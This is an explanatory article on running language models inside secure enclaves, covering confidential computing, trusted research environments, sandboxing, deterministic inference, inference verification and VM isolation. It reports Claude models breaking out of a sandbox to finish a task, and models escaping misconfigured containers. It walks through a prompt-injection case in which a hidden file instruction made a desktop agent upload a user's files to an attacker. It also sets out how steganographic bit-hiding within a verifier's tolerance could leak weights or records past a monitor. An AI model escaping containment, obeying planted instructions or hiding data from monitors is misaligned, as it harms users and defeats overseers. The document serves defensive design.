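# Running language models inside a secure enclave: isolation, administrative rights and data containment

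## What a secure enclave is and whom it protects from whom

A secure enclave is an isolated computing environment. The processor, the software that manages the machine, or the surrounding network enforces its boundary, which the software inside does not control. Research organisations use enclaves to let analysts work on confidential records, companies use them to run programs on someone else's hardware, and AI developers use them to run language models and the code those models write. An enclave can provide one of three protections without providing the other two. It can hide its contents from the owner of the machine, keep sensitive data from leaving with the people who analyse it, or protect everything outside from the software inside.

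### The layers of a machine

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory and processor time, and a process has to go through it to reach a file, a device or the network. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the kernel can therefore read the memory of every process.

A container is a program packaged with the files it depends on. The kernel runs it with a restricted view of the rest of the system. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes the technique as a form of operating system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Krzyzanowski (2025) points out in *Containment* that containers on one machine share one kernel, so an attacker who breaks into it could compromise all of them.

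A virtual machine (VM) is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and kernel. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into VMs and controls what each can reach. The physical machine and the software that manages it are called the host, and each VM is called a guest. An intruder who takes over a guest's kernel controls, in principle, only that guest. Krzyzanowski cautions that a compromised VM inside an organisation is not much different from a compromised physical machine there. It can still attack other machines over the network.

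Each of these boundaries restrains the software inside it but not the layer underneath. A hypervisor can read a guest's memory much as a kernel can read a process's. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider in a conventional hosted AI service can read anything in host memory. Cohere has a reason to stress this gap because it sells a product meant to close it, but the claim follows from how virtualisation works.

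A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor protects even from the host's operating system and administrators. In the common mechanism, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* outlines, an engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The region can be as small as part of one program. If it covers a whole virtual machine, that machine is called a confidential VM, and the host cannot read its memory.

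### A language model as a workload

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training produces these weights, and they are usually the developer's most valuable asset. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them through the layers of weights, and turns the result back into text.

In practice, a large language model has to compute on unencrypted data. Homomorphic encryption is a way of computing on data without decrypting it. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it is not yet mature enough for inference on the largest models, which have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The prompt, the answer and the weights are therefore all unencrypted in one place at the same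 time, and the practical question is who can see them there.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised collection of examples. The training program must read these examples unencrypted. It produces a new set of weights, which may carry some of the examples' content with them. In reinforcement learning, the training program has the model produce attempts at a task, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is programming, the training system has to run large numbers of model-written programs before anyone has read them.

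An agent is a model connected to tools by a program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it. One common tool is a shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. The commands the model writes there can open files, install software and start network connections, using whatever rights its account has. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can therefore cause harm without a person acting on its output.

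### Hiding the contents from the host

In hardware security, "enclave" means a trusted execution environment (TEE) or the isolated area within one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give "secure enclave" as another name for the whole environment, while *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (Zobaed and Salehi, 2023) uses "enclave" for the protected area that holds code and data.

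The standard definition comes from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code that processes it. Its examples of unauthorised parties include other applications on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner, and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

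Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, treat the host as "potentially misbehaving" but say they do not presume malice. A host runs a great deal of software, any of which may have flaws, so a customer gains something by not having to trust it, even if the operator is honest.

Krzyzanowski describes a similar mechanism in Windows, where the hypervisor sets aside memory that even a compromised Windows kernel cannot read. Microsoft also calls these regions enclaves. They suit a laptop whose user worries about malware, but are less suited to a rented server, because the tenant would still have to trust whoever runs the hypervisor. The Consortium limits its own definition to protection rooted in hardware, reasoning that a breach in any layer can undo the security of the layers above it.

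The definition covers only unauthorised parties, and the software inside a TEE is authorised. This gap matters a good deal for language models. If a model in a confidential VM posts a patient's file to a public website, all three properties still hold, because no outsider has read the protected memory and no one has altered the data or the code. Attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what software the TEE started with, would also still be correct.

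### Keeping data from leaving with the analyst

Research computing centres also use the term "secure enclave" in a different sense. *Use Cases for High Performance Research Desktops* (Henschel, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) describes secure enclaves as places to work with health information, restricted research data, and data under restrictive licences, and nothing in its description requires special processors. Indiana University used a remote desktop to give researchers from several universities access to one, where they ran ordinary statistical packages such as SPSS and RStudio.

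In Britain, the usual name for a secure enclave is trusted research environment; O'Reilly (2024), in *SATRE*, lists "data safe haven" and "secure data environment" as alternatives. Instead of receiving a copy of the data, as in the older practice, analysts log in remotely and work where the data is held. Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) describes this change as a decisive pivot. The guiding framework is the Five Safes, developed by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Its five parts are safe people (trained and approved researchers), safe projects (a legitimate purpose), safe settings (a controlled place to work), safe data (records with identifying details reduced) and safe outputs (results that reveal no individual).

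The last of these covers what can leave the closed environment. Under Health Data Research UK's *SAFE Outputs*, researchers apply to take out derived data or code they have written, and the operator assesses each application. Only material that discloses nothing about individuals may leave, and it passes through a checkpoint that the guidance calls an airlock.

The adversary here is the analyst, who may be dishonest but is probably more often careless. The operator is trusted by definition, since O'Reilly describes such an environment as "a computing service provided by a trusted organisation" that puts the Five Safes into practice. A TEE, by contrast, assumes that the operator is untrusted. Much of the protection also comes from procedures, which is why the SATRE specification, an attempt to standardise these environments across the UK, covers information governance and data management as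 well as computing technology. Its developers wrote it because operators had been interpreting a range of frameworks, laws and guidance separately, with inconsistent results.

European law has adopted the model for health data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space and entered into force in March 2025. According to JD Supra's *Preparing for the European Health Data Space*, holders of health data must make it available for research, and users need permits from public bodies set up for the purpose to access it in "secure processing environments". A hospital that wants to train a model on records from elsewhere may well encounter this kind of enclave before the hardware kind.

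### Protecting the outside from the software

Programmers usually call the remaining type a sandbox. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects US government definitions, describes sandboxing as a way to execute untrusted programs safely by confining their memory accesses and controlling their use of system resources. A sandbox protects against the program inside it, so it is useful even when its contents are public.

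Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes three causes of harm by a language model: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and outside attacks that reach the agent through files, tools or the network. A model can misbehave without hostile intent. Anthropic reports that it has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish an assigned task. A boundary that limits what the agent can reach works the same way against all three causes, so its builder does not have to predict which one will occur.

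| Type of enclave | What it protects | Adversary | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE or confidential VM | Data, weights and code in use | The host: its owner, administrators and software | Anything the software inside sends out |
| Closed research environment | Records under analysis | The analyst | Anything the operator can read |
| Sandbox | The host, the network and other people's systems | The software inside, and whoever steers it | Anything the host can read, and data that leaves by a permitted route |

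The gaps in the last column are easy to leave open. An encrypted VM with open internet access hides its memory from the host but does nothing to keep the agent or its data inside. A well-built sandbox on an ordinary rented server keeps the agent from getting out, but the server's administrators can read everything the agent works on.

A sandbox can protect the computer it runs on without preventing data from leaving. Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outside party, involving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that ran code inside a VM. The VM could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them through the approved service to the attacker's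 account. The proxy that screened the traffic checked only the destination, so it allowed the upload. In Anthropic's account the sandbox "worked perfectly", and it did protect the rest of the user's computer, but not the files in the folder.

The aims can also conflict. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software could not see inside Cowork's VM. The reason was that the isolation containing the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic's remedy was to export event logs for administrators to read afterwards, which it admits falls short of live monitoring. Cowork ran in an ordinary VM, whose memory the host can inspect. A confidential VM would prevent that, so monitoring would presumably be harder still, and the monitor would have to be built into the guest or placed on the network.

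Reshetova and Bilbao note that the host keeps full control over a confidential VM's processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can withdraw them at any moment. They leave such denial of service outside their threat model. Although this is a weakness for a customer who depends on the service, it happens to help with containment, because someone who has to stop a misbehaving agent can cut off its resources using controls the agent cannot reach from inside the enclave. This works only if the person with access to those controls is willing to use them.

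### A hospital, a rented machine and a model with a shell

For example, a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters and answer doctors' questions about patients' histories. It licenses a model from a developer and rents a VM with AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic that such models use) from a cloud operator. It fine-tunes the model on patient records inside the VM, then runs it there as an agent with a shell so that the model can search the records and write small programs to analyse them.

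Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the model owner, the data owner and the service provider as the three parties to such an arrangement. Each owner wants to keep its property confidential without having to trust anyone else, and the provider wants to be able to assure them that it cannot see it. NVIDIA, which makes AI accelerators, adds that the provider cannot assume a tenant's workload is benign, because it might contain malicious code or try to break into the host. For the hospital, the list should also include the patients, who have the most to lose and no access to the system, and the model, which is not a legal party but handles everything the others want to protect.

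| Party | What it has at stake | What it could take from the others, or do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Their medical records | Very little directly; text in a form or message could carry hidden instructions to the agent |
| Hospital | The records in its care, and its investment in the fine-tuned model | A copy of the developer's weights; more of the patients' data than their care requires; an attack on the host from inside the guest |
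| Model owner | The original weights and the model's design | Records, prompts and answers, if software it supplies logs them or sends them out |
| Cloud operator | Its hosts and its other customers | Records and weights from the guest's memory, unless hardware prevents it |
| The model, as an agent | Nothing of its own | Any file its account can read, sent to any address the network allows; damage to the records themselves |

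A confidential VM addresses the cloud operator's row of the table but leaves most of the other rows unchanged. It does not by itself resolve the partly conflicting demands of the hospital and the model owner. The model owner wants the hospital to use the weights without being able to copy them, but a hospital with guest root, meaning full administrative rights inside the VM, can ordinarily read any file there, including the weights. The hospital wants to verify that the software handling its records does not log or copy them, so it needs some way to inspect that software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting both parties confirm which software is running and audit where their data goes within it. This works only if the software is fixed and open to audit, which is hard to reconcile with giving an administrator the power to change it at will.

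Fine-tuning makes ownership less clear. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an organisation that adapts a base model on its own data may itself become the model owner. The hospital's new weights contain the developer's work and may also contain traces of the patient records. A thief who copied them could harm both the developer and the patients, and the hospital could not safely publish them even if the developer agreed. *Confidential Inference Systems* excludes training and fine-tuning from its scope, so its design covers inference on the hospital's model but not the fine-tuning that produces it.

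The two halves also need different boundaries. The VM needs no internet connection while it fine-tunes. It takes in records and base weights and outputs new weights, so the hospital can concentrate on the host and that one output. The agent needs standing connections, at least to the records and the doctors who use it, and each connection is the kind of opening that let the files out of Cowork.

Contracts, professional rules and the threat of prosecution restrain the hospital's staff, the developer and the cloud operator, but not the model, which is another way its row in the table differs from the others. A closed research environment relies heavily on these restraints when it begins with safe people. The hospital's agent does the analyst's job of reading the records, writing the queries and producing the results, but a confidentiality agreement would not meaningfully bind it. Training and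 instructions do influence the agent, but Anthropic's view of its own models is that such measures shape what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. The hospital therefore has to set the agent's limits in the machine and the network around it.

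## What non-deterministic software changes

A common reason for putting hard limits around a language model is that it can produce different results when given the same task twice. Engineers call such software non-deterministic, but they use the word loosely for several properties that have different consequences for an enclave. Variation between runs matters more for checking afterwards that a server ran the model it was supposed to run than for setting the boundary, because most of the reasons for outside limits would still apply if the model always gave the same result.

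### Four properties that get confused

A program is probabilistic if it draws its output at random, with some outputs more likely than others. It is non-deterministic if the same code can give different outputs for the same input. It is unpredictable if nobody can say what it will output without running it. It is untrusted if the designers of the surrounding system have decided not to rely on its good behaviour.

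A program can have one of these properties without the others. A card-shuffling program is probabilistic, but it produces the same shuffle every time it starts from the same recorded seed, the number from which it generates a random-looking sequence. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length, is deterministic but unpredictable by design, and most secure systems trust it. A calculator downloaded from a stranger may be predictable in every test, but a careful administrator would still run it in a sandbox.

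Programming theory distinguishes more sharply than everyday usage between probabilistic choices, which have known probabilities, and non-deterministic choices, which have no probabilities attached. *noDice* (2026) presents a method for analysing programs that contain both, which finds the maximum probability of an outcome. Replacing each non-deterministic choice with a fair coin flip gives only an approximation, and trying every combination of choices takes an exponential number of calculations. Security engineers also have reason to consider the maximum probability. If a harmful command appears only when a server is unusually busy, its past frequency is a poor guide to the risk once an attacker can make the server busy.

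### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A small piece of ordinary code, the sampler, then turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out the usual formula:

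pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours high logits. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9, and T is 1. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.9) about 6.69, which gives probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies the gap between the logits by ten, and the probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature zero the sampler takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing at random.

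To draw a token, the sampler can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and, in this example, return the first token if the number is below 0.525. Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, get the same odds with the Gumbel-Max trick, in which the sampler adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total. Either way, the random numbers come from a seed, so an operator who records the seed can reproduce a probabilistic model's output as long as the logits stay the same.

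### Why results differ at temperature zero

In practice the logits vary slightly. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and the rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. The calculation (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros), while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1.

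Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to how servers batch requests. A server normally processes several users' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy it is. The routines on its graphics processor (GPU) split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order in which one user's numbers are added depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had attributed the variation to the GPU's parallel cores finishing in a different order each time, but the lab found this explanation mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same GPU with the same data gave identical results to the last bit. The whole calculation that produces a token also gives identical results if the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

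The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the example above, a draw of 0.5248 selects the first token, whose exact probability is 0.52498. If rounding lowers that token's logit by 0.001, its probability falls to 0.52473 and the same draw selects the second token. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

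That fork is harmless, but some are not. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy. If the model is an agent, it may issue a different shell command as a result.

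### What deterministic serving costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Programmers call these routines batch-invariant kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's ordinary settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one routine was improved.

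Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program, with an average slowdown of 34.35% on its two faster configurations. LMSYS compares this with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version, although the two figures come from different workloads. In LMSYS's repeatability tests, ordinary serving produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

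On a shared service, one request that needs determinism can also force its whole batch onto the slower routines, according to *LLM-42* (2026). In one measurement, this cut the batch's throughput by 56%. The system's developers suspect this is why deterministic inference is still mostly limited to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) also found that batch invariance slowed every operation it measured. It proposes padding the batches instead, which requires only that a request's position within a batch not affect its result. Most standard routines already have this weaker property.

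Support has widened since 2025. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required NVIDIA hardware with compute capability (NVIDIA's numbering for generations of its hardware) 9.0. The page now lists NVIDIA GPUs from 8.0 upwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel's accelerators. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes an example for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. The September 2025 release did not support such models. The mode remains off by default.

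Thinking Machines Lab notes that its method gives repeatable results only on one combination of hardware and software, and that a different GPU or library version may give a different number. The method suits the hospital from the earlier example better than it suits a public service, because the hospital rents a known machine, controls when the software changes and doesn't share batches with outside users. The hospital could probably accept answers that take a third longer if it can reproduce them.

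The same techniques can extend to training. LMSYS reports that two independent reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical curves once it had also fixed the order of operations in the training software. An auditor could in principle repeat a training run to confirm that the recorded code and data produced the recorded weights, but would have to compare the weights because matching curves are weaker evidence.

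### Why the limits belong outside the model

The argument for outside enforcement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attestation establishes which code and starting state a machine loaded.
2. The same code and weights can produce harmless or harmful actions, depending on what the model reads and which tokens the sampler draws.
3. Tests cover only some of those inputs and draws.
4. A limit that must hold in every case therefore needs something other than the model to enforce it.

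The first premise follows from what attestation is, regardless of which hardware signs the statement. An operator can include the model's standing instructions and temperature in the attested state, but not input that arrives later, such as a referral letter the following week.

The hospital's agent illustrates the second. On one run, it may draft a discharge letter. On the next, it may read a form with hidden instructions and send the patient's file to an outside address. The attestation is the same for both runs.

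The third premise follows partly from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to test. Testers can instead estimate a failure rate from a sample, but the estimate is weak when failures are rare and serious. If 10,000 independent tests produce no harmful action, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, agents that take a million actions a day could take up to 300 harmful ones daily. The bound also assumes that real inputs resemble the test inputs, and this assumption fails when an attacker looks for inputs that the tests missed.

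All this is true of ordinary software too. Nobody has tested a web browser on every possible page, and attestation would not reveal a bug in one, which is why browsers run much of their own code in sandboxes. But programmers can read a browser's source code, trace a fault to a line and, for small critical components, prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. There is no comparable way to inspect billions of weights and conclude that a model will never send a file to the wrong place. Adding a second model to review the first one's actions may make failures rarer, but the second and third premises also apply to the reviewer.

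The enforcing component should therefore be simple code whose behaviour people can check. On the blog of SIGPLAN, the Association for Computing Machinery's programming-languages group, Barke, Durak and colleagues describe a control layer between a model and the rest of a system. For example, when a user asks the model to book a flight, the model requests a booking tool, and the control layer makes the call only if that tool is on a list of permitted tools. Barke and colleagues argue that this layer can contain the effects even if the model behaves unpredictably. They call it a virtual machine, by analogy with the software layer that runs Java programs. It is not a guest on a hypervisor, so it offers no protection against an agent that can alter the control software. To protect against such an agent, the check has to run somewhere the agent's account cannot reach, such as the host or the network.

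Some rules are also hard to write. A list of permitted tools can block an unknown program, but it cannot detect prohibited content in a permitted message. The files left Cowork through this kind of gap. Barke, Durak and colleagues mention FIDES, a Microsoft Research system that goes further by attaching confidentiality labels to data and restricting what an agent may do with labelled material. They also warn that a model denied one piece of data might infer it from other data it is allowed to see. Outside enforcement can limit the damage, but how far depends on how much the permitted actions allow.

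### A model that always repeats itself

Suppose the hospital runs its agent at temperature zero with batch-invariant routines on one fixed type of GPU, so that the same input always gives the same output. If non-determinism were the reason for outside limits, the hospital could then relax them.

If an agent were deterministic, testers would need only one run per input, since repeating the test could not reveal anything new. After an incident, investigators could replay the recorded session and watch the agent produce the same harmful command, then change one element at a time to find the cause. The recording would have to capture everything the agent read, including file contents, command results and perhaps the time of day. A replay that left these out could diverge at the first step.

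But the hospital would still not know what the agent will do with tomorrow's letters. Each letter is a new input, and changing a single word creates another. As with a hash function, the only general way to find the output is to run the model. The hospital could run a known letter in advance and store the answer, but that would make only that case predictable. So the second premise loses only its clause about sampling, and the third only the part about untested draws. The conclusion still follows because it rests on unpredictability, so whether the model is random matters little when designing the boundary.

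### Checking outputs by computing them again

Repeatability is more valuable against a different threat, that of a server not running the model correctly. An intruder may have altered the software, or the operator may have substituted a cheaper model. The cause can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Attestation can show that the server started with the right software, and recomputing the outputs tests whether it then ran the model correctly.

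On a fixed stack of hardware and software with deterministic routines, a verifier can run the model again and check whether every token matches. Karvonen and colleagues designed their method for the more common situation, in which the provider and the verifier use different GPUs or software and small differences are normal. The provider and the verifier share a seed. The verifier feeds the whole conversation, including the provider's answer, through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass to get the logits at every position. It then regenerates the random sampling noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and finds the token with the highest score, which is the one the provider should have returned. If the provider returned a different token, the verifier records how far that token's score falls below the highest. A small gap is consistent with rounding, but a large gap, or too many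 small ones, suggests that the provider did not run the expected computation.

The verifier feeds in the provider's answer because, if it wrote its own from scratch, one harmless mismatch would make the two texts diverge and every later comparison worthless. Using the existing answer also saves time, because a GPU can process existing text about three to five times faster than it can generate new text.

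Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives. After 300 tokens, their test almost perfectly distinguished a correctly run model from one whose weights the provider had compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to cut costs. Small changes were harder to detect when the verifier had to accept several kinds of honest hardware. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the variation between GPU types hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One software implementation differed from the other honest ones about as much as a deliberately degraded configuration did, so the researchers had to decide whether to count it as honest.

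Other methods avoid some of these difficulties but have drawbacks. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, without anyone repeating it, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing compressed records of the model's internal numbers is fast and detected the 4-bit compression within two tokens. However, it shows only that the model would produce those numbers when given that text, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and pass the check.

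### What fits inside the tolerance

A verifier that tolerates small differences has to accept more than one token at some positions, and an intruder can use the choice between them to send a message. Suppose that, after the sampler adds its random amounts, two tokens have totals of 2.51 and 2.50. Rounding on an uncompromised server could put either one first, so the verifier accepts both. An intruder who controls the server can return one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice who receives it can recover the bit. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking material is called steganography.

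Rinberg and colleagues studied how much of a model's weights an attacker could steal by this route. They assume the attacker fully controls the inference server and can alter every message leaving it, while an outside accomplice can choose the prompts, seeds and sampling settings. In their defence, the gateway in front of the server logs each input, output and seed, and an isolated verification server recomputes a random selection of the outputs.

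The defence works only if the verification server is trustworthy, the log is tamper-evident, and the attacker cannot predict which messages will be checked. The analysis excludes physical theft and leaks through timing or power use. The defence also creates a risk for the hospital that is not apparent when the only concern is weight theft. The verification server needs the weights and the patients' conversations in readable form, so the hospital has a second machine to protect, with a log full of medical data.

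The number of tokens that the verifier would accept at each position limits how much information an attacker can hide in an answer. If it would accept any of n tokens at a position, the attacker can hide at most log₂ n bits there without failing the check. One acceptable token leaves no room for hidden information, two allow one bit and eight allow three. Adding these limits across all positions gives the maximum for the whole answer. Without any check, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would allow almost 17 bits per token, though the resulting text would be gibberish.

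In the experiments, rounding left more than one choice possible for only about 2% of tokens. If each had two options, the average would be 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a simplification, and they leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that produce many more such tokens.

They tested the scheme on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B, they report that it cut the information an attacker could extract to below 0.5%, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 10⁻² in its abstract but as 10⁻² per cent in its list of contributions, a hundredfold difference that would matter a good deal to the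 staff investigating the alarms.

The bound gives more protection to large secrets than to small ones. A service that generates a billion tokens a day, with one hidden bit per token, could leak 125 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 22 years, and the model would be worthless long before then. But if a patient's record is 10 kilobytes of text, the same channel could leak 12,500 records a day. Cutting the channel to 0.02 bits per token would still allow 250 records a day. Even at that lower rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 12,800 tokens, which a busy hospital agent could produce in an afternoon. Capping the total volume of output slows all of these thefts in proportion, but the cap would have to be very tight to protect a key.

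Deciding when to raise an alarm is harder than calculating the bound. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest traffic from four models and found harmless mismatches in 0.40 to 1.75% of tokens. Because answers contain many tokens, between 41 and 87% of complete answers had at least one mismatch, so an alarm that reacted to every one would go off constantly. Their monitor gathers evidence across many answers, giving weight to mismatches that rounding does not easily explain. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. That guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used for calibration, so an upgrade may require calibrating again.

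The monitor quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed. Attackers who knew it could confine themselves to the closest ties, and on some models the monitor missed them when they leaked data slowly. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates may be low enough to protect a large set of weights but do not prevent the theft of small secrets. Keeping seeds from attackers helps, although the server needs them to sample.

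Rinberg and colleagues also exclude the case in which a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The equivalent gap is serious for a hospital trying to protect patient records. If hidden instructions in a form lead the agent to copy a patient's history into its reply, the server has still run the model correctly. A verifier that reruns the model with the same input and seed will get matching tokens, so the reply will pass the check with the entire history in plain text.

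## Isolation: containers, virtual machines and dedicated hardware

A limit enforced outside the model holds only while nothing inside the isolated environment can reach the software that enforces it. How hard that software is to reach depends mainly on what the two sides share, which may range from a kernel, for two programs on one machine, to only a network, for two computers in different rooms. Isolation in this sense serves only one of the three aims, which is to protect the host and everything beyond it from the software inside.

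### What the two sides share

A process makes system calls to request kernel services, such as opening a file or sending data. Each call runs kernel code on input the process chooses, and a flaw in that code may let the process take control of the kernel. Agache, Brooker and colleagues report in *Firecracker* (2020), their paper on the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

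A VM replaces most of this shared surface with a smaller one. On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, inside the host's kernel, runs guests on the processor. The VM monitor, an ordinary process on the host, sets up a guest and emulates its devices.

| Form of isolation | What the inside and the host share | What one exploitable bug exposes | Start-up time and extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
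| Process with filtered system calls | The host's kernel, through the permitted calls | The whole host, if the bug is in the kernel | Milliseconds; almost none |
| Container | The host's kernel, usually through more calls | The host and every other container on it | Usually under a second; little |
| User-space kernel | A short list of system calls to the host | One restricted process; taking the host needs a second bug | Close to a container; some for the second kernel |
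| MicroVM | The processor, KVM and a few virtual devices | The guest, if the bug is in its kernel; a restricted process, if in the monitor; the host, if in KVM | About an eighth of a second; a few megabytes plus the guest's own kernel |
| Full VM | The same, with many more virtual devices | The same, though the monitor often runs unrestricted | Seconds; over 100 megabytes plus a full operating system |
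| Separate physical machine | The network and the system that manages the machines | That machine | Minutes; a whole computer |

A system-call filter works well for a program when somebody has listed in advance the system calls it needs, but nobody can write that list for an agent that analyses a spreadsheet today and compiles a library tomorrow. According to gVisor, an open-source isolation project that began at Google, a filter general enough for most workloads has to leave most of the kernel exposed.

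A container caps processor time and memory, but its programs still run on the host's kernel. In tests, language models have escaped from misconfigured containers.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process, and its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in a table it keeps and makes no call to the host at all. Other requests do lead it to call the host, but only under a strict filter. An attacker would therefore need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The drawback is that gVisor's developers must rewrite every Linux feature a program might use. Some programs fail because a feature is missing, and those that make many system calls run more slowly.

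Sources disagree on whether this is weaker than a VM. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks it below full virtualisation because it still relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that VM monitors often run without their own sandbox. That is a fair criticism of many full VMs, but Firecracker's developers designed it to avoid both problems.

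In 2020, QEMU, the general-purpose monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulated over 40 devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and offered virtual disks, network cards, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. A wrapper called the jailer restricts each Firecracker process to 24 system calls, so a guest that took over its monitor would still be tightly sandboxed. Agache and colleagues measured the monitor's memory overhead at about 3 megabytes per VM, compared with 13 for Cloud Hypervisor, a related program, and 131 for QEMU. Firecracker could start a guest's application code in under 125 milliseconds. Much of that speed came from a stripped-down guest kernel, since the standard Ubuntu kernel of the time took 900 milliseconds longer to start.

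A full VM is usually no better isolated than a microVM, judged by what each shares with the host. The full VM supports more hardware and operating systems, which gives an attacker more code to probe.

A separate machine removes the hypervisor and the shared processor as routes of attack, but the network and the management system remain. The main drawback is paying for idle capacity. In production, Lambda promises guests up to ten times the processor time and memory its servers have, which works because most guests are idle at any moment. A hospital that reserves a machine for one agent pays for the whole machine even when the agent is idle.

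### How a virtual machine confines its guest

A processor normally lets the kernel run certain instructions that ordinary programs cannot. Hardware virtualisation adds another division, between a host mode and a guest mode. The guest's kernel keeps its usual powers over the guest's programs, but the whole guest, including its kernel, runs in the restricted guest mode. If the guest attempts an operation that the hypervisor has reserved, the processor suspends the guest and passes control to the hypervisor (a VM exit). The hypervisor handles or refuses the request, then resumes the guest.

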